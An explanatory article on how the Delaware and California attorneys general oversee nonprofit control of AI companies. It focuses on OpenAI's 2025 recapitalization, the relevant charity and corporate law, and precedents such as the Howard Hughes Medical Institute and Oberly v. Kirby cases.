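# Nonprofit control of AI companies: how state attorneys general oversee changes to charitable structures

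## What a nonprofit-controlled AI company is

A nonprofit-controlled AI company is a business that develops artificial intelligence and is controlled by a charity that can appoint and remove its directors. The main example is OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT. A charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds and sells the AI models, even though investors and employees own most of the shares. The Foundation's directors must use that power to serve its public aim that advanced AI should benefit everyone.

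The public does not elect those directors. In the United States, state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, are mainly responsible for overseeing charities on the public's behalf. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the restructuring that gave OpenAI its present form in October 2025.

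### A corporation with no owners

A nonprofit corporation can hold property, hire staff, sign contracts, go to court and make money, just as a business corporation can. Unlike a business corporation, it has no stockholders to elect the directors and share in the profits, and it must spend any surplus on the purpose for which its founders set it up.

OpenAI's founders put these terms into its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a Delaware corporation, on 8 December 2015. The charity later sent a copy to California's charity registry with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate, the corporation has no capital stock. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and none of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If the corporation closed, whatever remained after debts would have to go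 to another tax-exempt charity, or to a government for a public purpose.

The charitable purpose is the public aim stated in the certificate, and everything the directors do has to serve it. In 2015, OpenAI's purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and the certificate added that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". By April 2025, the purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's first restructuring plan. OpenAI's published charter of principles defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically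 valuable work".

The change matters because a charity can tell fairly easily whether it is funding research, but making sure that a technology benefits humanity is an outcome that it might pursue by building the technology, helping somebody else build it, or holding back. OpenAI's charter allows for more than one approach, since it treats the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it.

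In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) said its founders chose a public charity because they believed it would be the most effective way to pursue the mission. This form is known as a 501(c)(3), after the section of the federal tax code that exempts charities from income tax. OpenAI received its exemption in November 2016.

### What the directors owe, and who can hold them to it

Under OpenAI's original bylaws, the board exercised all of the corporation's powers. The directors were also its only voting members, and the members elected and removed directors, so the board chose its own directors. On the 2017 form, OpenAI listed Christopher Clark, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as its three directors.

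Such a board's freedom is limited because each director has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for the organisation. Loyalty means making decisions for the charity's benefit, not for the director's own or that of another company in which the director has an interest. Care means that directors must find out what they need to know before deciding. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, states that the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit itself, its mission, and its public beneficiaries.

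A duty is worth little unless someone can enforce it. Stockholders who think a business's directors have betrayed them can vote against those directors, sell their shares, or sue on the company's behalf. A charity's beneficiaries can usually do none of this, because they have no votes or shares and courts rarely give ordinary members of the public standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to challenge how a charity is run. The directors are unlikely to sue themselves. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole", which cannot bring a case in a Delaware court.

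In the United States, state attorneys general can enforce a nonprofit's duty to its beneficiaries. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit corporations. The Delaware Department of Justice identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Without an attorney general, almost nobody could enforce a duty owed to so broad a group. California's attorney general has a similar role towards charities that do business or hold assets in the state.

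### How a charity can control a business

A charity may own all or part of a business. Owning shares gives it a claim on the company's profits and on the company's value if someone buys it. Control is the power to decide who runs the company. Ownership and control usually go together because most shares carry votes, but lawyers can separate them. They can make the charity the managing partner of a business in which other people have invested, or create a special class of stock that elects the directors while other investors' shares entitle them to part of the profits. OpenAI has used both methods.

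When a charity controls such a business, each has its own board. The charity's directors owe their duties to the charitable purpose, including when they use their power over the company. The company's directors owe duties under whatever law governs the company. An attorney general's authority over charities applies to the charity's board, so the attorney general must exercise much of their influence over the business through the charity. If the charity gives up control of the company, the attorney general loses most of that influence.

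Federal tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations, and it limits how much of a business a private foundation may hold. A charity's name does not determine its classification. Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains how OpenAI's nonprofit continues to qualify as a public charity, though some commentators supposed that it had become a private foundation when it took the name "Foundation" in 2025.

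### What a public benefit corporation is

The company under the Foundation is a public benefit corporation, or PBC. The Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024) describes a PBC as "a for-profit corporation", so it is not a charity. Its stockholders can receive dividends and sell their shares. Unlike an ordinary for-profit corporation, a PBC has a charter that names a public benefit, which its directors must consider.

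Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 and made it easier to adopt in 2020, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note on a recent Delaware ruling. Directors of a conventional corporation work for the stockholders. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) quotes the court as saying that these directors may consider other groups "only instrumentally", as a means to the stockholders' gain. When they sell control of the company, they must seek the highest price reasonably available, a rule that lawyers call *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The court held that this rule does not bind the directors of a PBC. Section 365 of the Delaware Code instead requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's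 conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter.

Suppose a company could earn a great deal by releasing an AI model now, but its engineers think three more months of testing would make the model safer for the public. Directors of a conventional corporation could wait if they believed waiting would pay in the long run, perhaps by avoiding lawsuits. Directors of a PBC could wait even if it would cost the stockholders money, but after weighing everything they could also decide to release the model now. A charity's directors would have to ask which course better served the charitable purpose, and could consider the revenue only to the extent that it helped serve that purpose.

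Enforcement also differs. By default, a PBC's directors owe members of the public no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue over the balancing. Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* sets this threshold. At OpenAI Group's October 2025 valuation of roughly $500 billion, 2% came to about $10 billion of stock. If a company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

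Not for Private Gain concluded from these rules that the only people who can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit are those with a financial reason to prefer profit. That is fair for a PBC that stands alone, which is what OpenAI was proposing when the signatories wrote. It is less accurate when a charity is a large stockholder. The OpenAI Foundation holds many times the 2% of stock needed to sue, and its directors owe their duties to the mission. But if its board chose not to act, a member of the public could not sue in its place.

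### OpenAI's structure in three steps

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a single nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., whose board of directors oversaw the research. Three of its founders, Altman, Musk and Greg Brockman, worried that Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, would build AGI first and put its shareholders ahead of everyone else. A nonprofit had no shareholders to favor, but it also couldn't raise money by selling shares, so it depended on gifts and loans. Donors gave about $130.5 million, according to Not for Private Gain.

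That was too little to pay for the computing power OpenAI had come to think it needed. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and offer employees a stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the company that managed the new arm. Investors could earn a capped return but could not choose the managers. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

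OpenAI also wrote the order of priorities into its contracts with investors. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the companies in the OpenAI group, warns on its first page that the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. It continues, "The Company may never make a profit". The nonprofit board's power over the business became visible to outsiders in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, though he returned within days.

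In its first plan for the third step, OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a PBC and remove it from the nonprofit's control, leaving the nonprofit with shares and a programme of charitable work. Jennings began her review in October 2024. After she and Bonta pressed the company, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the deal, which it calls the recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. OpenAI, Inc. became the OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, which has the same mission as the Foundation and ordinary shares in place of the capped returns.

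According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. On those figures, the charity was not the largest stockholder. It controls the company because it alone holds Class N stock, a special class of shares with the right to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time.

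So the charity was at the top of the structure in all three periods, but the law and contracts governing the business beneath it changed. Between 2019 and 2025, the operating agreement required the business to put the mission above profit. Not for Private Gain pointed out in a follow-up letter about the revised plan that a PBC's directors have no such duty by default. They must instead balance the mission against other interests, including the stockholders' financial interests. The attorneys general obtained a partial replacement for the earlier duty, which requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. On all other questions, the ordinary balancing rule applies unless the Foundation uses its powers to influence the company's decision.

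### The size of the charity

Charities have controlled companies before, but few have controlled one like OpenAI. In Taylor (2025), *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor described the OpenAI Foundation on the day of the recapitalization as one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. A tax filing that The New York Times obtained in December 2026 supports this description. The newspaper's report, quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), ranked the Foundation as the country's largest charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The Foundation had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Nearly all of its new wealth consists of shares, and rights to shares, in the company it controls.

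The OpenAI Foundation was still a small grantmaker in 2025, when it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. It describes itself as a separate nonprofit that runs its own charitable work while keeping control of OpenAI Group, which is an unusual role for a grantmaker. The same board is responsible for both the charitable work and the company, so it has a say in how one of the world's leading AI developers tests and releases its models. The Foundation's wealth also rises and falls with the company's share price. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) that other nonprofits have raised concerns about the Foundation's independence and accountability.

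OpenAI may soon have many more stockholders. It filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public but has not settled on a date. Inside Philanthropy (2026) called a charity steering a company through a stock-market listing "an unusual arrangement".

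## Which attorney general has authority, and under what law

Two attorneys general have authority over the OpenAI Foundation, Delaware's because the foundation is incorporated there and California's because it operates and holds assets there. Delaware's power comes mostly from common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, and California's comes mostly from a statute. Either official could have asked a court to stop the 2025 recapitalization. Neither state appears to have had a law requiring an official's consent before the deal could proceed, although news reports often described consent as required.

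Every state attorney general has a role known as *parens patriae*, which Evelyn Brody traced in the Indiana Law Journal to the English view of the sovereign as father of the country. The role does not let an attorney general choose a charity's purpose. Brody points out that a nonprofit's assets do not belong to the government, and that the people who create, fund and run it decide whom it serves. Jennings and Bonta could therefore hold OpenAI to its own mission, but charity law gave them no power to replace it with one they thought better.

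The details vary by state and by whether the charity is a trust or a corporation. In a charitable trust, trustees hold property under the terms of a trust document. In a charitable corporation, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, the corporation owns the property and directors manage it. Much of the argument over which law governs OpenAI is about how much that difference matters.

### Delaware's common-law role

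Delaware's General Corporation Law governs both nonprofit corporations and businesses, according to Independent Sector's *State laws for charitable organizations* (2016). Judges have defined most of the attorney general's role. Cases usually start in the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate and trust disputes without a jury. Appeals go to the Supreme Court of Delaware.

Much of this work is routine. In a case the Court of Chancery decided in April 2026 (Delaware Courts, 2026), a woman asked the court to confirm her election as sole director of a small foundation, effective about six months before the meeting that elected her. The attorney general accepted the election but objected to the date. The ruling describes the attorney general's "long-standing common law responsibility" to protect the beneficiaries of charities under Delaware law.

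### The charity that owned an aircraft company

Delaware has dealt before with a charity that controlled a large technology company. In 1953 the industrialist Howard Hughes created the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a Delaware nonprofit corporation for medical research, and gave it all the stock of Hughes Aircraft, so whoever controlled the Institute also controlled the company. By 1982 Hughes Aircraft was a major defence contractor with about 64,300 employees and $4.4 billion in sales.

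The Institute's certificate put it under a single "Trustee", an office Hughes held. He could name his successor, but he died in 1976 without doing so, and an Executive Committee he had appointed kept running the Institute. In 1978 Delaware's attorney general and William Lummis, who administered Hughes's estate in Delaware, asked the Court of Chancery to name a new Trustee. Shortly afterwards the committee amended the certificate to abolish the office and give itself control.

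In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery first had to decide who could bring the case. Lummis argued that he had inherited Hughes's position, or at least had a duty to see that somebody filled it. The court dismissed him from the suit because the attorney general has "the exclusive power to bring actions to enforce charitable trusts". It reasoned that a charity's beneficiaries are a large and shifting group, and often none of them can prove that they will benefit. If any of them could sue, the charity might face endless litigation, so one public official should decide when to go to court. The Institute opposed Lummis but never disputed the attorney general's authority.

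The attorney general then went to trial alone. The dispute was over whether Hughes had ever adopted a 20-word sentence in the Institute's bylaws that would have passed the Trustee's powers to the committee. This was hard to establish because Hughes lived in isolation and gave most of his orders orally through aides. Even his secretary had not seen him in person after 1961. But he had been furious about a similar sentence a few years earlier, and none of his close associates could remember hearing that he had agreed to the new one. In *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), Chancellor Brown of the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Hughes had never adopted the sentence.

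The committee's fallback argument was that, with Hughes dead, it was the only governing body left, so the corporation statute let it amend the certificate. Brown rejected this too. He found that Hughes had delegated management of the Institute but kept control, which included the right to decide who would manage it, so the amendment was void. Because the public had an interest in how the charity was run, Brown concluded that the court must name trustees itself.

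The court appointed eight trustees that year, according to the Institute, now called HHMI. In 1985 the trustees met for nine hours and chose General Motors' offer of about $5.2 billion for Hughes Aircraft over bids from Ford and Boeing, the Los Angeles Times reported in *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985).

Delaware's attorney general changed who decided the future of a defence company by going to court over who controlled a charity, without needing any authority over the company itself. The Hughes cases are good authority for acting when somebody takes control of a charity without the legal right to it, but they offer much less help against a properly appointed board that makes a bad decision. This limits their use as a precedent for OpenAI, which had a full board, whereas the Institute had a vacant office and an invalid amendment.

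### What *Oberly v. Kirby* decided

The leading case on bad decisions is the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The F.M. Kirby Foundation, a family charity, had about 80% of its assets in the stock of one company, Alleghany, and federal tax law required it to sell most of that stock. In 1985 it swapped its shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned, both valued at market prices. Fred Kirby chaired Alleghany and presided over the charity's board, and all four of the charity's directors personally held large blocks of Alleghany stock. The charity never hired an investment bank to assess whether the deal was fair.

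Attorney General Charles Oberly argued that the swap was unfair to the charity and asked for enough independent directors to end the family's control. He wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost always bars trustees from dealing with a charity for their own benefit. He said that charitable trusts and charitable corporations do the same work, so the same standard should apply to both.

The court disagreed, reasoning that a founder who sets up a corporation chooses the more flexible rules of corporate law and that this choice deserves respect. Under those rules, a deal in which directors have a personal interest can stand if independent directors approve it or a court finds it fair. If no independent group has approved the deal, the directors must prove its "entire fairness", which covers both the price and the process that led to the deal.

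However, the court did not treat a charity exactly like a business. Those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the corporation's powers, even if the directors followed the right procedure. Not for Private Gain relied heavily on this passage when it opposed OpenAI's first plan. But in the same paragraph, the court also warned that courts cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions if they are valid on their face.

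The court also said that the attorney general has the power and the duty to challenge a deal in court if it involves a conflict of interest, no independent committee has approved it, and the attorney general believes it harms the charity. It said that an attorney general who does nothing effectively ratifies the deal on the beneficiaries' behalf. Oberly had complained that this left the public dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law plainly places the burden on the attorney general, and that even a total ban on such deals would need someone to enforce it.

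Attorney General Oberly won nothing in the case that most clearly sets out his office's power. The court found that the Kirby charity had to sell, that its other options were worse, and that its lawyer had bargained hard. It also left Fred Kirby in place, although he had served for eleven years as the only member of a charity whose certificate required at least three. By the time anyone sued, he had filled the vacancies with his wife and children. A board that can show independent directors, outside advice and real negotiation has a good chance of defeating a challenge in Delaware.

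### California's supervision statute

California's main law on charity oversight is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580 of the Government Code. It gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, making charities comply with their founding documents, and protecting their assets.

In April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta to sue OpenAI. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) cites most of the Act's sections that matter for the company. Section 12582.1 covers any "foreign" charitable corporation, meaning one formed outside California, that does business or holds property in the state for charitable purposes. OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, registered to do business in California on 7 January 2016, less than a month after its incorporation,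 and has always had its headquarters there.

Section 12588 lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes. The office can order any "corporation, or other person", not only the charity and its directors, to give evidence under oath and produce records. That wording could cover the for-profit companies beneath OpenAI's nonprofit. Section 12591 preserves the powers the attorney general already had under common law.

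California courts also treat the assets of a charitable corporation as "impressed with a charitable trust", which means the corporation owns them but must use them for the purpose for which it received them. Bonta's office used this language from early in its review. In a letter of 6 December 2024 asking OpenAI about its restructuring, a deputy attorney general cited the office's "responsibility to protect assets held in charitable trust", as Khari Johnson of CalMatters reported. California's attorney general can also let a private person sue in the state's name, as a "relator". Bonta refused that status to Elon Musk and Shivon Zilis in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

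### The Corporations Code, and whether it applies

Another California law, the Corporations Code, has stricter rules for charities that sell their assets or turn into businesses. In that code, a "public benefit corporation" is a nonprofit charity, but in Delaware the same term means a for-profit company such as OpenAI Group.

- **Section 5250** lets the attorney general examine a charity at any time to see whether it has departed from its purposes, and sue to correct it.
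- **Section 5913** requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside its usual activities. The attorney general can waive the notice.
- **Section 5813.5** requires a charity that has assets to obtain the attorney general's written approval before it amends its articles to become a business corporation.

The legislature wrote these sections for charities formed under California's nonprofit law, and OpenAI formed its charity under Delaware's, which is a strong reason to think they do not bind OpenAI directly. Section 5813.5 is also hard to apply because OpenAI, Inc. itself remained a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (May 2025) stated that OpenAI planned no "conversion" of the nonprofit.

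The *Petition for Attorney General Action* did argue that section 5913 applied to an earlier deal. In 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff, its existing work and its computing resources from the nonprofit to its new for-profit arm, and the petition argued that it should have reported the transfer to the attorney general. OpenAI answered that it had, citing a registration filing from November 2020. That was 20 months after it announced the new structure in March 2019, so the filing might satisfy a general duty to keep the regulator informed, but it would not be advance notice under section 5913. OpenAI did not say whether it thought the section applied.

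It is also unclear whether section 5913 of the Corporations Code applied to the 2025 deal. The California Attorney General's memorandum records that OpenAI gave notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October, but does not name the law that required it. The deal closed on 28 October, 18 days after the first notice. If section 5913 did apply, the attorney general must have waived the rest of the notice period. The question made little practical difference, because the Government Code gave the attorney general authority over OpenAI either way, and Bonta's office had by then been asking questions for most of a year.

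### Delaware law or California law

OpenAI's critics wanted California law to govern as much of the case as possible. The obstacle was the internal affairs doctrine, under which the state of incorporation regulates how a corporation runs itself. The doctrine spares companies from conflicting rules in different states.

The petitioners accepted that Delaware law governs matters such as how OpenAI's nonprofit adopts bylaws and holds meetings. But they argued that California law governs the charitable trust on its assets, because the nonprofit had built up those assets in California. They relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 California appeal decision that recognises a "vital limitation" on the internal affairs doctrine where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction.

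Whether California or Delaware law applies could affect the result. OpenAI's original certificate committed it to seek to open source its technology where applicable. A 2020 amendment replaced that with a commitment to seek to distribute the technology for the public's benefit. The petitioners argued that under California's trust doctrine, money and technology OpenAI had acquired before the amendment must still serve the older purpose. Delaware law is less favourable to that argument. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Supreme Court of Delaware said that a founder's gift to a charitable corporation belongs to it outright, for use in its corporate purposes. This makes it easier to argue that if the board validly changes those purposes, existing assets can be used for the new ones.

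OpenAI declined to argue about the scope of the attorney general's authority or the choice between the two states' laws, writing that these questions were "not profitably addressed" while it was cooperating with both offices. It had little to gain from telling Bonta that he lacked authority while it wanted him not to sue. It did dispute the petitioners' use of California's trust cases, which it said involved fraudulent telemarketing and charities that gave assets to their own members. It also noted that a court had yet to decide whether Musk's early donations had created an enforceable charitable trust.

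The California memorandum settled the practical question, because OpenAI signed it and its recitals describe OpenAI's nonprofit as a foreign corporation covered by the Act. However, the nonprofit's directors owe their duties "in accordance with Delaware law", and disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. This resembles the division the petitioners proposed, but it is weaker than a ruling in their favour. The memorandum does not adopt their theory that California's trust doctrine controls the assets, and it does not affect either side's rights in other litigation.

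Neither state deferred to the other. Jennings disclosed her own investigation in a friend-of-the-court brief in Musk's federal lawsuit in California, as reported in Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). The two offices then coordinated their reviews, so OpenAI never faced contradictory demands that a judge would have had to choose between.

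### Four things that people call "approval"

Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI's plan "requires approval" from both attorneys general. After the deal, MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition* said the two officials had "approved" it. "Approval" can refer to four different legal acts, and OpenAI's position differed under each.

| Legal act | What it does | Delaware | California |
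|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory consent | Makes a deal unlawful until the official agrees | Not required | Not required, on the better reading of the Corporations Code |
| Notice period | Makes the charity tell the official and wait, but silence is enough | Not required | Uncertain under section 5913; OpenAI gave notice in October 2025 |
| Promise not to object | Commits the official not to challenge the deal, usually on conditions | Not required by law; OpenAI obtained it on 28 October 2025 | Not required by law; OpenAI obtained it on 27 October 2025 |
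| Court order | Settles a dispute and binds the parties | Not needed, because Jennings did not sue | Not needed, because Bonta did not sue |

Section 5914 of California's Corporations Code and the sections that follow it require a nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility to get the attorney general's written consent before it sells or transfers a substantial part of its assets. The petitioners pointed to the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies and California regulators made them fund independent foundations with the value of their charitable assets. OpenAI correctly replied that those cases rested on a health-care statute that did not apply to it. Bonta could still have demanded a similar result, but he would have had to persuade OpenAI or a judge because he could not block the transaction by withholding consent.

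Both states promised OpenAI that they would not object to the deal. California's promise depends on OpenAI having given the office accurate information, having omitted no material fact, and having had no material change in its business that would have required it to update that information. Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". A court order would have been harder to reopen, but someone would have had to bring the deal before a judge to get one.

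In Delaware, the attorney general's written statement of no objection may amount to approval of OpenAI's recapitalization. *Oberly v. Kirby* held that the attorney general's silence effectively ratifies a deal on the beneficiaries' behalf when the deal involves a conflict of interest, and a written statement should do at least as much. A later attorney general would then have difficulty challenging the recapitalization itself, unless OpenAI had misled the office. The state would keep its power over what the Foundation's directors do next.

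If the law did not require these promises, timing is probably a large part of why OpenAI spent a year negotiating for them. According to Fortune, OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Filing a lawsuit does not automatically stop a deal, but charity cases can be slow. The Hughes litigation began in 1978, and the court ruled on control of the Institute in 1984. The Kirby litigation took almost five years. Both sides would have known that even an attorney general with an uncertain case could make OpenAI miss its deadline.

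### Where the authority stops

Because a charity regulator's power is over the charity itself, a court may reject an attorney general's suit against a company in which the charity merely owns shares. In a 1980 decision, available on the case-law website Leagle, New York's highest court held that "in these particular circumstances" the attorney general had no standing to sue a corporation for breach of fiduciary duty and unpaid dividends on behalf of the people a charity served. The charity had received its shares in the corporation as an outright gift. The decision does not bind Delaware or California, but it shows the risk of suing the company directly. In the Hughes litigation, Delaware's attorney general avoided that risk by suing the charity.

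OpenAI's first plan alarmed its critics because it would have left the nonprofit with shares in an independent PBC. Jennings and Bonta could still have supervised the nonprofit's money and grants, but Not for Private Gain warned that the plan would separate the development of AGI from "any duty to the public enforceable by elected officials". Attorneys general have even less authority over a PBC that never had a charitable parent. Such a company has no charitable assets to protect and no charity's board to sue, so an attorney general must rely on laws that apply to any business, such as consumer protection.

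Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, is one such company. It is a Delaware PBC, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of its stock that carries the right to elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. This stock looks similar to the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock, since both let people who are supposed to put humanity's interests first choose the directors of an AI company.

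Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a different legal form from the OpenAI Foundation. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described it as a "purpose trust" under Delaware common law, with the same purpose as the company. A purpose trust pursues an aim rather than benefiting named people, and it need not be a charity. Anthropic also said that a large enough supermajority of its stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the OpenAI Foundation gave up comparable rights, its directors would have to justify the decision under their charitable duties, and the attorneys general could challenge it. Delaware's attorney general has no such established role at Anthropic. To gain one, the office would probably have to persuade a court that a trust for the benefit of humanity is legally charitable, regardless of its label.

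## Opening the review and gathering the facts

An attorney general often learns of a charity's planned deal from a newspaper, a complaint or somebody else's lawsuit, and then writes to the charity with questions. If the answers are inadequate, the attorney general can compel evidence or go to court. The California and Delaware attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's plans for more than a year and did most of the work in private. The public record consists mainly of a few letters, a court brief and the documents that ended the review.

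### How the two reviews began

The attorneys general received complaints about OpenAI before anyone outside the company knew of a restructuring plan. On 9 January 2024, about seven weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Altman, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) urged Bonta to investigate whether to seek the nonprofit's dissolution. It sent similar complaints to Delaware.

It is unclear when California began investigating OpenAI. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that his office had investigated OpenAI's plans "over the last year and a half". That would put the start around April 2024, months before the first press reports of a plan. Yet Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024) described talks with California as still at an early stage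 in November 2024. Bonta's office may have been quietly looking into OpenAI since the complaints, or his timeframe may have been imprecise.

Delaware's review has a firmer starting date. In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI would move control of its main business from the nonprofit to a for-profit public benefit corporation. Jennings, who represents the charity's beneficiaries, opened a review on 9 October and wrote to OpenAI's lawyers that month. Jennings was relying on press reports of the charity's plans. "If these reports are true", Jennings wrote, the office should be able to review the terms before any deal closed. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) published parts of the letter.

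OpenAI answered that it looked forward to further discussions, and Taylor promised that the nonprofit would receive full value for its stake in any restructuring. The company had a strong reason to cooperate because, according to Axios, it had promised investors that it would convert within two years or let them take their money back. No documents were published as a result of the letter, but OpenAI had to finish designing its plan while a regulator was already asking to see it.

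### What an office can demand

Early in California's review, deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024, asking it to explain its restructuring plan, how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and what those assets were worth. OpenAI had until 8 January to reply, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*.

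A letter like this is a request, but California law also lets the state order people to produce records and give evidence under oath. An order to testify or hand over documents is called a subpoena, and a court can punish anyone who defies it. An attorney general who sues can also use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence.

Neither Delaware's closing announcement nor the California memorandum mentions a subpoena. In the memorandum, the California Attorney General (2025) describes the evidence as documents and information that OpenAI and its advisers provided. With a voluntary request, the office avoids months of argument about which records it may see, and a company that needs to move quickly avoids a public dispute. But the company makes the first decision about which documents are relevant, and its staff do not have to answer under oath.

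### The December 2024 proposal

OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. The new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that its existing structure stopped the board from directly considering the interests of those who would finance the mission.

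The attorneys general now had a public proposal to review, but it left out much of what they would need to know. The following April, Not for Private Gain compared the plan with OpenAI's existing safeguards and still had to mark several entries "unknown", including whether most of the new company's directors would be independent.

Three days after OpenAI published the plan, Jennings told the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit that Delaware was investigating. The judge was about to decide whether to issue a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the existing position until trial. Musk and the other plaintiffs replied that Delaware's interest was welcome but late, and that the state had already failed as a regulator, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

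The complaint is partly fair about earlier years. OpenAI moved its staff and existing work into a for-profit arm in 2019, and neither attorney general went to court over it. The complaint is less persuasive about the new plan, because Jennings started asking questions before OpenAI published the plan and more than a year before the deal closed.

### Outside pressure in April 2025

Two groups of critics wrote to the attorneys general that spring. The *Petition for Attorney General Action*, dated 9 April, asked Bonta to investigate, sue, and halt the restructuring while the state established what the charity's assets were worth. Not for Private Gain sent a letter to both offices on 17 April. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that more than 30 experts signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees.

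Not for Private Gain included thirteen questions for the attorneys general to put to OpenAI. Many of them concerned records that only the company had:

- What alternatives had the board considered before deciding to give up control?
- Had the board approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring, and what had management told the directors about it?
- Which directors were taking part in the decision, and would any of them receive shares in the new company?
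- What did OpenAI's internal analyses say about the value of profits above the investors' caps, which would otherwise go to the nonprofit?

Unlike campaigners, an attorney general can demand such records. The questions also suited Delaware law, under which courts look closely at conflicts of interest and at how a board reached its decision. Neither office published OpenAI's answers, if it obtained them.

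The offices also had to consider the motives of the people sending them information. Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, had urged Bonta in December to stop the conversion. Musk, who owned another competitor, asked California to join his lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta's office declined in April because it did not think Musk had shown that this would benefit the public. According to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, the office added that Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for private purposes, a reference to a $97 billion bid for control in February. A rival's evidence can still be accurate, and Bonta kept the state's own investigation open.

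### Why OpenAI reversed its plan

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all, although the for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation.

Each party credits the people it would most like to see credited for the change. The Delaware Department of Justice attributed it to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI told Bonta's office that its board had decided after "serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders, and engagement with both attorneys general. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed the open letter, said that when the attorneys general took on a wealthy opponent, public advocacy had put "wind at their back". He was speaking in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded a week after the deal closed.

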